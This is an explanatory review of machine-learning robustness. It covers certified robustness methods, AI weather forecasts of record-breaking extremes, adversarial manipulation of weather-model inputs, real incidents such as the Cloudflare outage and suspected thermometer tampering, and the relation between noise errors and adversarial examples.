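Certifying 50,000 photographs this way takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, according to *RRISE* (2026). Certified accuracy also falls sharply if the model was never trained on noisy data (*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, 2026). One remedy is to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) did this with an image-generating model and trained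 the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes.

Regression has received less attention. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, average the predictions for the noisy copies instead of taking a vote. If C is the variance of those predictions, the average moves by less than ε for every change shorter than

R = σ × √(log(1 + ε²/C)).

For the demand line with noise of 1 °C, C is 100. A tolerance of 15 MW gives a radius of 1.09 °C, although the true limit is 1.5 °C. Zhang and Frank also derive a tighter bound that uses the slope of the averaged model, which gives exactly 1.5 °C for a straight line. In practice, both bounds are estimated from samples, so they hold with high probability rather than certainty. Zhang and Frank's experiments test the rotation angle of handwritten digits, so they provide little evidence about tabular data.

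### Networks with a built-in limit

A classifier's score cannot cross zero until the input has moved a distance of at least |score| / L, where L is the Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which the score can change. This distance is called the certified radius. The linear reserve-plant classifier has 100 weights of size 0.1, so L = √(100 × 0.1²) = 1, and a score of −0.5 gives a certified radius of 0.5. For AlexNet, the layer-by-layer upper limit on L is about 790,000, so a score of 10 would certify a radius of about 0.00001.

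Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid this by building every layer so that it cannot increase the distance between two inputs. L is then at most 1 for the whole network, however many layers it has. They trained such networks with up to 2 billion parameters. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, allows a comparison with smoothing:

| Method | Radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
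|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing with denoising, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 0.5 | 79% | 74% |
| Smoothing with denoising, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 1.0 | 79% | 64% |
| Smoothing with denoising, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 3.0 | 68% | 29% |
| Built-in limit, Hu and colleagues | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
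| Built-in limit, Hu and colleagues | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Smoothing does much better, but Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 images, so the 64 percent figure could be off by about nine points either way. The built-in limit certifies predictions without noisy copies or any chance of statistical error. On CIFAR-10, a model with this limit, trained with extra generated images, reached 92.7 percent accuracy and 81.7 percent certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14. The competition figures are not comparable because they limit the change to each pixel separately.

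A radius of 1 is also small. An attacker can change one pixel value from black to white, but one who changes all 150,528 values in an ImageNet photograph equally must keep each change below one brightness step out of 255.

### Certificates around ordinary inputs

Nearly all of these certificates are *local*. A certificate for 22 °C with a radius of 1 °C covers readings from 21 to 23 °C, but gives no guarantee about the forecast for a reading of 220 °C.

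A large certified radius does not show that an input is normal or that the prediction is right. The company could get a certificate with a large radius even at 220 °C. The simple reserve-plant classifier has a score of 0.2 × (x − 30), so its answer at 22 °C can flip after a change of 8 °C, but its answer at 220 °C holds for any change smaller than 190 °C. Similarly, the demand tree's forecast stays at 1,140 MW all the way down to 33 °C.

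Certified accuracy guards against this on test records by counting only correct answers. On a new day, nobody knows the correct answer yet, and the certificate guarantees only that small changes to the input will not alter the model's answer.

### Guarantees for every input

*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) describes *global* robustness, which requires that perturbations leave the answer unchanged for every possible input. Taken literally, this is impossible for a useful classifier of continuous measurements, because two inputs on opposite sides of its decision boundary can be arbitrarily close.

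A weaker global question is how much of the input space is unstable. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) count the regions in which a limited change to chosen features can move the prediction by more than a set margin. Their count is approximate, with a bound on its error. They tested the method on 3,194 cases with 10 to 100 trees each. The regions cover every possible value, including 220, but the count does not limit how large the worst error can be.

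A Lipschitz constant does limit the forecast at 220, but the limit grows with the distance between inputs. With L = 10, the forecasts for 22 and 220 can differ by up to 1,980 MW, and the demand line's forecasts differ by exactly that much.

Output bounds don't grow as inputs become more extreme. Adding up the highest leaf value from each tree in a boosted ensemble gives a ceiling that holds for every input, even if no input reaches it. The company can impose a similar limit on any model by clipping its forecasts to between 700 and 1,400 MW, provided it handles NaN separately.

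*Monotonicity* is another global property, and knowledge of the subject often justifies it. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) gives the example that larger debt should not lower the predicted risk of default. A designer can penalise violations during training, but *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) warns that this enforces the rule only around the training data. Using only non-negative weights and activation functions that never decrease, such as ReLU, enforces it everywhere. A third option, listed in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), is to train without the constraint and verify the property afterwards.

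Monotone models are also easy to bound. If the output never falls when an input rises, its lowest value over any set of input ranges occurs when every input is at its minimum, and its highest when every input is at its maximum. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, extend this to functions that both rise and fall, which they represent as the difference between two monotone networks. Evaluating both networks at the two extremes is enough to bound the difference.

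Some splits give tighter bounds than others. The function 1 − |x − 1| runs from 0 to 1 for x between 0 and 2. Writing it as x − 2 × max(x − 1, 0) gives bounds of −2 and 2, while min(x, 1) − max(x − 1, 0) gives −1 and 1. No split can give a narrower range, because the function rises by 1 and then falls by 1. Fingerhut and colleagues train their networks to find good splits. On deep networks, the resulting ranges were 5.1 percent wider than those from the method that searches for the best α, but took far less time to compute. Accuracy was slightly lower, with an R² of 0.987 instead of 0.993 for eight-layer networks on a pendulum simulation.

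A monotone demand model that predicts 1,150 MW at 35 °C and has a ceiling of 1,400 MW must predict between 1,150 and 1,400 MW at both 41 and 220 °C. This rules out a forecast of 3,000 MW. But if 220 is a typo for 22, for which the company wants 1,020 MW, the same guarantee means the forecast will be at least 130 MW too high.

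## How do AI weather models cope with record-breaking weather and falsified observations?

The demand model takes the day's temperature as given, but a company that buys power for tomorrow needs a forecast of it. Weather centres now produce such forecasts with machine-learning models as well as older physics-based models. Researchers have tested the new models on record-breaking weather and, separately, on falsified observations.

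### From observations to a forecast

AI weather models learn from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, whereas physics-based models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere. A state is a global grid of values for temperature, wind, pressure and other quantities. The AI model takes the latest state, predicts the one several hours later, and then uses that prediction as input for the next step. Most training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European weather centre ECMWF produced by combining old observations with a physics-based model. AI models typically learn from data from 1979 to the late 2010s.

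A deterministic model trained to minimise squared error gives a single forecast that approximates the average of the possible outcomes. For example, if tomorrow's high will be 36 °C with a cold front and 42 °C without one, and both are equally likely, the best forecast under squared error is 39 °C, even though that high won't occur.

An ensemble forecast consists of many forecasts, called members, each representing a possible outcome. If 10 of 50 members predict temperatures above 40 °C, the ensemble gives a 20 percent chance of exceeding 40 °C. Physics-based ensembles start their members from slightly different states, while AI ensembles often use random numbers inside the network to make their members differ.

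Both kinds of model need a starting state, and instruments are rarely exactly at the grid points. Weather centres therefore merge observations with a short-range forecast from the previous state, a process called data assimilation. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes this as balancing disagreement with the observations against disagreement with the earlier forecast. As a simplified example, suppose the earlier forecast gives 22 °C at a grid point and a nearby thermometer reads 26 °C. If both have errors of the same typical size, the merged value is 24 °C. If three more equally accurate thermometers read 22 °C, the merged value falls to 22.8 °C, so genuine readings nearby weaken the effect of a forged one.

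### Physics-based forecasts did better on records

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three deterministic AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. A record was a value more extreme than any in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020, land areas outside Antarctica had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting every grid point and time separately.

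Across all weather, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. On record-breaking weather alone, HRES did better at almost every lead time (the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes), and its advantage was largest in the first days. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their size, and the underestimate grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues compared this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data and saw strong evidence of a structural problem with extrapolation. Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, concluded in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, KIT (2026), that "physics-based models remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

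### Even a perfect forecast underpredicts extremes

A growing underestimate doesn't require a cap. Let the outcome be

Y = S + N,

where S is the part that a forecaster can predict and N is noise that nobody can. Both follow a standard normal distribution, so each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best possible mean forecast is S. Now look only at the days when the outcome was 4. Since S and N have the same distribution, each contributed half on average, so the perfect forecast averages 2 on those days. It averages 3 on days when the outcome was 6. The underestimate grows steadily with the outcome, although the forecast has no upper limit.

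The same forecast also predicts extremes less often than they occur. If the old record is 3, the outcome exceeds it about once in 60 days, but the forecast exceeds it only about once in 740 days. None of this is a mistake, because on days when the forecast is 4, the outcome averages 4.

Testing only on days when something extreme happened favors forecasts that exaggerate. Statisticians call this problem the *forecaster's dilemma*. The table compares the perfect mean forecast with two others.

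| Forecast | Mean squared error, all days | Average forecast when the outcome is 4 | Mean squared error when the outcome is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect mean, S | 1 | 2 | 4.5 |
| One plausible outcome, S plus new noise | 2 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Exaggeration, 2 × S | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Doubling the signal makes the forecast twice as bad overall but less than half as bad on the extreme days.

The second row of the table applies to HRES, which simulates one plausible course of the weather rather than averaging over many. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that this explains its good results on records, but the example doesn't support that explanation. A single plausible outcome exceeds the old record as often as the real weather does. On the days when the real outcome is 4, however, it also averages only 2, and its error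 is larger than that of the mean forecast. To do better on those days, a model must either have more information about the coming weather or exaggerate. Wessel and colleagues' own data suggest that HRES differs from a random ensemble member. On heat records, it was above the average of ECMWF's ensemble more than 80 percent of the time, whereas an interchangeable member of a sound ensemble would be above it about half the time.

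### Misses, false alarms and the choice of truth

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts both kinds of error on a common set of forecasts for 2022. Zhang also led the original study. The new paper uses operational versions of the AI models and adds Aurora, another deterministic model. In the table, "missed" is the share of actual records that a model didn't forecast, and "false alarms" is the share of forecast records that didn't happen.

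| Model | Heat, missed | Heat, false alarms | Wind, missed | Wind, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 96% | 76% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 90% | 36% |

HRES missed fewer heat records partly because it forecast 1.5 times as many as occurred, while GraphCast forecast 0.6 times as many. For wind, HRES forecast almost exactly as many records as occurred and did better than GraphCast and Pangu-Weather on both misses and false alarms, so over-forecasting can't explain its lead over those two.

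HRES again had the smallest squared error on the records that occurred. The ranking changed under a score that covers all days but gives more weight to extreme values, and at longer lead times HRES did worse than all the AI models. That score isn't neutral either, because it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. When Biegert and colleagues separated how informative the forecasts were from how well their size and frequency matched reality, all the models were about equally informative, with Pangu-Weather slightly behind. An earlier comparison, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), corrected every model's forecasts in the same way before scoring them. GraphCast and FuXi were then more informative about extremes than HRES in most settings.

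A city that must evacuate people may accept many false alarms to avoid missing an event. A power company might not, if each false alarm means buying power that nobody uses. No score can determine the right balance between false alarms and missed events for both of them.

The result also depends on which dataset counts as the truth. Most comparisons use either ERA5 or HRES-fc0, the starting states of the HRES forecasts. Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and mainly evaluated the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0. When they also evaluated operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against HRES-fc0, HRES still did better on record-breaking events.

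*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and measured every model's errors against both datasets. The table shows typical (root-mean-square) errors two days ahead, all for the same set of records, identified using ERA5.

| Records | HRES, against ERA5 | AI models, against ERA5 | HRES, against HRES-fc0 | AI models, against HRES-fc0 |
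|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | 2.27 | 1.42 to 1.48 | 0.87 | 1.40 to 1.49 |
| Cold (°C) | 2.51 | 1.91 to 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.69 to 1.70 |
| Wind (m/s) | 1.35 | 1.50 to 1.60 | 1.16 | 1.43 to 1.53 |

For temperature, which kind of model is most accurate depends on the dataset used to check the forecasts, even when the forecasts and selected events stay the same. Each kind does best against the dataset it started from, and this holds over all weather, not just records. For wind, HRES has the smallest error on these records against either dataset.

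### AI ensembles beyond the record

A deterministic forecast of 39 °C gives no probability for 43 °C. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore asked whether AI ensembles assign the right probability to record-breaking weather. Zhang and colleagues had expected ensembles to have similar trouble because they are trained on the same historical data, and Zhang's team is now testing them as well, according to Physics World.

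Van Velthoven and colleagues used two *proper* scores, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. For both, lower is better. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The other also takes account of how far the weather goes beyond the record u:

tail score = ∫ [F(z) − 1(x ≤ z)]² dz, for z from u upwards.

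F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature is at or below z, x is the actual temperature, and 1(x ≤ z) is 1 if x is at or below z and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the record is 40 °C and the day will reach either 39 or 43 °C, with equal chances.

| Forecast | Tail score if 39 °C | Tail score if 43 °C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the members at 39, half at 43 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All members at 39 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
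| All members at 43 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

The honest forecast has the best average score over all days, but a test restricted to days that reached 43 °C would give a perfect score to a forecast that always predicts 43 °C.

The study covered land areas in 2022 and compared four AI ensembles (ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini) with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, IFS-ENS. Records came from ERA5 for 1979 to 2021. To test more extreme values, Van Velthoven and colleagues also moved the threshold beyond the record, in units of the standard deviation of that month's yearly extremes. The table shows the range of improvement in tail score over IFS-ENS across the four AI ensembles, with ERA5 as the reference.

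| Threshold | 2 days ahead | 10 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, at the record | 18 to 34% | 2 to 10% |
| Heat, two units beyond | 55 to 62% | 26 to 46% |
| Cold, at the record | 34 to 41% | 9 to 17% |
| Cold, two units beyond | 20 to 42% | −4% for U-Cast, better for the others |

The wind results were weaker. In two-day forecasts at the record, three of the AI ensembles improved on IFS-ENS by 16 to 19 percent, but GenCast-mini, a small version of Google's GenCast, was 29 percent worse. In ten-day forecasts at two units beyond the record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were both about 5 percent worse than IFS-ENS, and only ArchesWeatherGen was still better.

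WeatherNext 2's large gains over IFS-ENS on deep heat records mostly reflect fewer false alarms. At two units beyond the record, IFS-ENS gave these events 8.3 times the probability justified by their frequency in ERA5. Only 28 of them occurred. On those 28, WeatherNext 2 had an 18 percent larger error than IFS-ENS over the whole forecast distribution, although its tail score over all cases was 61 percent better. Giving a low probability to events that don't happen is a real skill, but it won't help much when a record is broken. For cold, WeatherNext 2 was better on the extremes themselves, with about half the tail score of IFS-ENS (lower is better) on the 203 cases that far beyond the record.

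Part of the AI ensembles' advantage may also come from using ERA5 to define the records, because IFS-ENS has a slightly different model climate. When scored against HRES-fc0 instead, three of the four AI ensembles were generally worse than IFS-ENS on heat at the record threshold, though most did better than IFS-ENS at thresholds further beyond the record. For wind, WeatherNext 2, which its developers had fine-tuned on HRES-fc0, kept an advantage, while ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast were about level with IFS-ENS.

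Wessel and colleagues studied only heat, using a finer grid and forecasts up to five days ahead. They tested WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, against HRES-fc0 for 2022. They also included a version of the physics-based ensemble with a standard statistical correction for bias and spread, because weather centres rarely use raw output.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, 3 days ahead | Records hotter than every member |
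|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, raw | (baseline) | 39 to 45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9 to 16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11 to 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9 to 17% |

On 19 July 2022, London broke its local temperature record. Every member of the raw physics-based ensemble was too cool in the forecasts issued 36 and 12 hours earlier, while the AI ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures close to the one observed. But over the whole year, the statistical correction alone brought the physics-based ensemble's share of completely missed records down to the level of the AI models. Much of its weakness in missing records therefore came from bias and spread, which a weather centre can fix easily. The AI models still had better Brier scores after the correction.

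The results again depended on which dataset was treated as the truth. HRES-fc0 contained 795,818 record-breaking cases and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. Measured against ERA5, the two AI models' advantage became inconsistent, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some lead times. An older GenCast trained on ERA5 showed the opposite pattern in 2020, clearly winning when measured against ERA5 and doing worst against HRES-fc0. Wessel and colleagues then checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for station records by 10 percent at 72 hours and 19 percent at 84 hours, and WeatherGen by 7 and 16 percent. Station data also feed into both reference datasets, but they are the closest to a neutral reference in any of these studies, and the AI ensembles did better on heat when measured against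 them.

### What remains of the original finding

Deterministic AI models miss more records than HRES when HRES-fc0 defines the records, and they underestimate the strength of record winds whichever dataset serves as the truth. A forecaster relying on one such model alone would get too few warnings. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies and concluded that physics-based models still predict records better. But nearly all of the record tests it found used deterministic models, and it excluded preprints such as the ensemble studies of October 2026.

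The claim that the models have a structural cap has much weaker support, because even a perfect mean forecast would show the growing underestimate. The ensemble results are evidence against a general inability to forecast beyond local records, at least for temperature, but they cover only one year, and neither ensemble study tested rainfall.

A local record also requires little extrapolation from a global model. A temperature of 41 °C would be a record for the power company, but the model's training data include many such temperatures from hotter places. Messori and colleagues cite the 2024 rainfall in Dubai, which GraphCast forecast up to eight days ahead even though it was about twice the highest amount in the training data for that region. Researchers who studied the case attribute the forecast to similar storms elsewhere in the training data. When researchers removed strong tropical cyclones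 from the training data of another model, FourCastNet, it predicted Category 5 storms poorly. Models that handle local records well may therefore still fail on weather without precedent anywhere.

### Falsified observations

Imgrund and colleagues attacked GenCast, which produces an ensemble by turning random noise into possible weather states. They assumed an attacker who controls the data from one polar-orbiting satellite, perhaps the country that operates it or someone who has broken into a ground station. The attacker has a complete copy of the model and wants it to predict an extreme event that won't happen, or to miss one that will.

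In their abstract, Imgrund and colleagues describe the attack as changing less than 0.1 percent of the measurements, comparable to tampering with a single satellite. In the experiments, however, they limited the size of the added noise rather than the number of altered values. They added the noise directly to the merged starting state, with an average of zero for each variable. Its standard deviation was at most 0.25 percent of the background error's standard deviation. The background error is the usual difference between the short-range forecast and the merged state.

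They chose 100 large cities and a random date in 2022 for each, and tried to create an extreme forecast two days ahead. An event counted as extreme if its departure from the seasonal norm exceeded the 99th percentile of yearly maximum departures. The noise levels in the table are percentages of the background error, and all figures are averages.

| Target | Noise needed for a false extreme | Change at the 0.25% limit | Chance of detection |
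|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | about 0.08% | 24.6 °C warmer | 2.96% |
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | 30.7 m/s faster | 3.07% |
| Rain over 12 hours | under 0.05% | 221 mm more | 0.20% |

The attack could also hide real events. Given altered data from two and a half days before the peak, GenCast no longer predicted the heavy rain that Cyclone Amphan brought to the target area in 2020. For the European heatwave of 2006, it predicted temperatures of only 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which would probably make a forecaster suspicious. It also no longer predicted that Hurricane Katrina would hit New Orleans in 2005.

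One GenCast starting state contains more than 5 million values. In a linear model with d inputs, deliberately chosen changes can affect the output about √d times as much as random changes of the same size, which here would be about 2,200 times. GenCast isn't linear, so this figure only indicates the scale.

The detection figures come from a test of whether the starting state contains more noise than usual. Imgrund and colleagues gave the defender ideal conditions, in which the normal amount of noise is constant and known exactly. Even so, the test would catch at most about 3 percent of the attacks. It measures only the total amount of noise, not its pattern, so the low figures rule out this kind of test but not every possible detector.

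Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, attacked FourCastNet under similar assumptions, knowing the model fully and changing its starting state directly. They tried to make the next day's forecast resemble the weather expected five days ahead. Changing only the temperature near the ground pulled the global temperature forecast towards this target. When they restricted the changes to a patch over South America, the forecast there shifted but didn't match the target, possibly because the model mixes information between neighbouring regions.

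The FourCastNet study reports that its changes were smaller than random noise the model is known to tolerate, at 0.565 times the size of the noise for the global temperature attack and 0.105 times for the patch. These ratios compare totals over all 20 variables in the model, but the global attack changed only one. Its change per altered value was therefore 0.565 × √20, or about 2.5 times as large as the noise. The study shows that an attacker can steer FourCastNet, but it is much weaker evidence than the GenCast study that imperceptible changes are enough.

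### How realistic are the attacks?

An attacker could plausibly have full knowledge of the model for now, since developers have published the weights of many leading weather models. Without the weights, an attacker would have to learn from the forecasts by trial and error. Imgrund and colleagues estimate that 1,000 trials, a low number for this kind of attack, would take about 500 days if the weather centre accepts new data every 12 hours. Neither study tested whether changes computed for a public model also work against a privately fine-tuned version.

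Direct access to the merged state is a bigger assumption. A satellite operator controls only some of the observations that go into it, and data assimilation mixes these with the previous forecast and with data from about a hundred other satellites and from balloons, aircraft and ground stations. To allow for this, Imgrund and colleagues set their noise limit well below one satellite's average share of the error. That makes the size of the change plausible, but the attack also requires a precise pattern across millions of values. They didn't test whether false satellite readings could produce that pattern after assimilation. The attacker would also have to predict the merged state before the weather centre has computed it, and keep the deception going as new forecasts replace old ones. Newer AI models that forecast directly from observations may remove some of these obstacles, because an attacker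 could calculate the effect of each false reading.

The tests also used a small version of the system, with a one-degree grid and the median of five ensemble members. In the tests by Wessel and colleagues, WeatherGen had 56 members and a grid four times as fine.

Neither study ran the same attack on a physics-based model. Small changes to the starting state grow in those models too, because the atmosphere is chaotic, and physics-based ensembles depend on this growth. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) distinguishes changes that reflect physically plausible variations in the atmosphere from those that exploit quirks of a model. If a physics-based model also predicted a heatwave from the falsified state, the attack would have exploited a real sensitivity of the weather rather than a quirk of GenCast; if it didn't, the reverse would be true. Without that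 comparison, the results show that AI models are vulnerable, but not that they are more vulnerable than the models they might replace.

### Skill and resistance in the same model

In separate tests on weather from 2022, GenCast's operational version predicted record heat better than ECMWF's ensemble, but its smaller version predicted heatwaves that never came after changes to its input data that were far smaller than the data's normal error. GraphCast's typical two-day error on a heat record, 1.4 °C, would shift the forecast from the power company's demand line by 14 MW, while the largest permitted attack on GenCast would shift it by 246 MW.

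These results are compatible because the tests on records measure average performance over natural starting states, while the attack looks for the worst case near one of them. A model that predicts records well must react strongly to its starting state, since the signs of a coming heatwave are in that state. Skill on natural extremes is therefore no evidence that a model can resist deliberately chosen changes to that state.

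## Can natural anomalies be told apart from deliberate manipulation?

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare's engineers at first mistook an internal fault for an attack. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites, and one of its machine-learning models scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. The software reads the model's features from a file that a database query rebuilds every five minutes. According to Cloudflare (2025), a change in database permissions made the query return duplicate rows, which pushed the file past the software's limit of 200 features. Cloudflare says the file doubled, but it normally held about 60 features, so it must have more than tripled. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) also reports that it grew from about 60 features to more than 200.

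The newer version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles the traffic, crashed and returned error pages. The older version kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers with rules that block bots would have turned away many human visitors.

The engineers had reasons to suspect an attack. The network kept failing and recovering, which is unusual for an internal fault. This happened because only some parts of the database had received the change, so good and bad files alternated. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to go down at the same time. There had also been a recent run of very large attacks that flood networks with traffic. The team took about two hours to become confident that the feature file was the trigger. They restored most traffic by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the first errors, by using an earlier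 copy of the file.

Somebody is suspected of artificially raising temperature readings at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports short spikes there on two evenings in April 2026. The reading jumped by 4 °C on 6 April and by 5 °C on 15 April, each time to the highest value of the day. On 15 April, it had already fallen from an afternoon peak of 18.8 °C when it rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes.

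Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, used this thermometer to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. The first spike won one user $14,000, according to *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Kim). NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that on 15 April, a trader staked $119 that the temperature would pass 18 °C and made a profit of $21,398. Bubblemaps, an analytics firm that NPR cites, found no such spike at any other station in the area.

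Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a tampering complaint with the airport police, who are investigating. The cause is unconfirmed, and nobody is publicly known to have been charged. The hair dryer mentioned in much of the coverage is a guess from online forums. In July, France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket (Mamudi, 2026, *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*), but that order doesn't establish what happened to the thermometer.

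A sensor reading settled these bets without a machine-learning model, but a model could easily have used the same reading. For example, the reading would have raised the forecast from the power company's demand line by 50 MW.

A filter for extreme values would have missed both problems, because 21.9 °C is well within the company's training range and each duplicated row at Cloudflare described an ordinary feature.

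### Random noise and attacks can lead to the same errors

Inside an image classifier, errors caused by random noise mostly look similar to errors that an attacker finds.

Suppose a classifier with 10,000 features classifies an input correctly. A tester makes many copies of the input and adds independent, bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every feature. The classifier gets 1 percent of the copies wrong. The noise in a typical copy has a length of about 0.1 × √10,000 = 10, so the nearest error might seem to be about that far from the original input.

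If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, only the part of the noise directed at the boundary matters. That part follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and it exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1 percent of the time. A 1 percent error rate therefore means the boundary is only about 0.23 away, and somebody who knows the right direction can cause an error with a change about 1/43 as long as the noise.

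Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, state the general rule. With noise of standard deviation σ and an error rate μ below one half,

distance to the boundary = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ).

This is the same expression as the certified radius in randomised smoothing, with p = 1 − μ. It doesn't include the number of features. In three dimensions, the same noise has a length of only about 0.17, so the boundary would be further away than a typical noisy copy.

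The distance of 0.23 to the nearest error depends on the assumption that the boundary is flat. Suppose instead that the classifier is right about everything within a distance of 10.16 from the input and wrong about everything beyond it. About 1 percent of the noisy copies would still be misclassified, because their distances from the input vary slightly around 10, but the nearest error would be 10.16 away.

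Even then, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary, according to a theorem that Ford and colleagues apply. In the example, a typical copy at distance 10 is only 0.16 from the wrong region. Noise from a camera or sensor can therefore bring an input close to an error without causing one, and an attacker then needs only a small further change.

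In experiments on two collections of photographs, most images were about as far from an error as the flat-boundary formula predicts. When noise of 0.08 per value was added to copies of one ImageNet photograph, 0.1 percent of them received one particular wrong answer. The formula predicts that this error is 0.246 away, and an attack found it at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any wrong answer found one at 0.024, so the formula gives roughly the right distance to a particular error, but other kinds of error can be closer.

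Ford and colleagues also drew two-dimensional slices through the space of images. In the slices they show, the errors from random noise and from an attack lay in the same connected region and differed only in their distance from the original image. An investigator who has a wrong answer but no clean copy of the input can't measure that distance. A deliberately chosen change is much smaller than the random noise that would cause the same error, which helps explain why a test for excess noise caught at most about 3 percent of the falsified weather states.

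### How far robustness to noise and to attack go together

If both kinds of error depend on how close the boundary is, moving it further away should reduce both. Ford and colleagues tried this by training an ImageNet classifier on noisy photographs. The table shows its accuracy on several kinds of altered photograph, averaged over five levels of severity.

| Change to the photographs | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
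|---|---|---|
| Bell-shaped noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Blur, as through glass | 26.4% | 39.4% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Altered contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |

Training on noise also made classifiers moderately harder to attack. Training on adversarial examples had similarly mixed effects on CIFAR-10, helping against noise and blur but lowering accuracy on the most severe contrast changes from 85.7 to 55.3 percent. Fog and contrast changes alter all the pixels in a coordinated way that random noise almost never reproduces, so moving the decision boundary farther away in the directions of noise won't necessarily help with them.

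Accuracy under noise is linked to resistance to attacks, so testing a model on noisy inputs is an easy check on a claimed defence. Several published methods seemed to stop attacks but had only made the gradient useless for finding them, and none of these methods improved accuracy under noise.

Later studies disagree about how far the link extends, partly because they test different natural changes. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2019) compared attacks with common disturbances such as blur and rotation and concluded that resistance to one is independent of resistance to the other. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) found a trade-off in which, for a given network design, training on adversarial examples usually made the classifier much worse on pictures from sources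 unlike its training data.

The evidence for a link is stronger for small random perturbations, but mainly in one direction. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 models. In most cases, training against attacks also improved resistance to random perturbations, often more than methods designed for that purpose. Methods designed for random perturbations kept higher accuracy on unaltered images but gave less protection against attacks.

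A model's accuracy under natural disturbances can also change while its resistance to attack stays poor. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports tests on image networks with internal bottlenecks of different widths. Accuracy on pictures with blur, noise or weather effects was 77.2 percent with the widest bottleneck and 50.2 percent with the narrowest, but resistance to attack was low at every width.

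Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, connect the two kinds of training mathematically. They prove a lower bound on the share of randomly perturbed copies that a classifier gets right. They write it in terms of the distance between two probability distributions, but most of the terms cancel, which leaves

share correct ≥ 1 − (average loss on random copies) / (smallest loss at any wrong answer).

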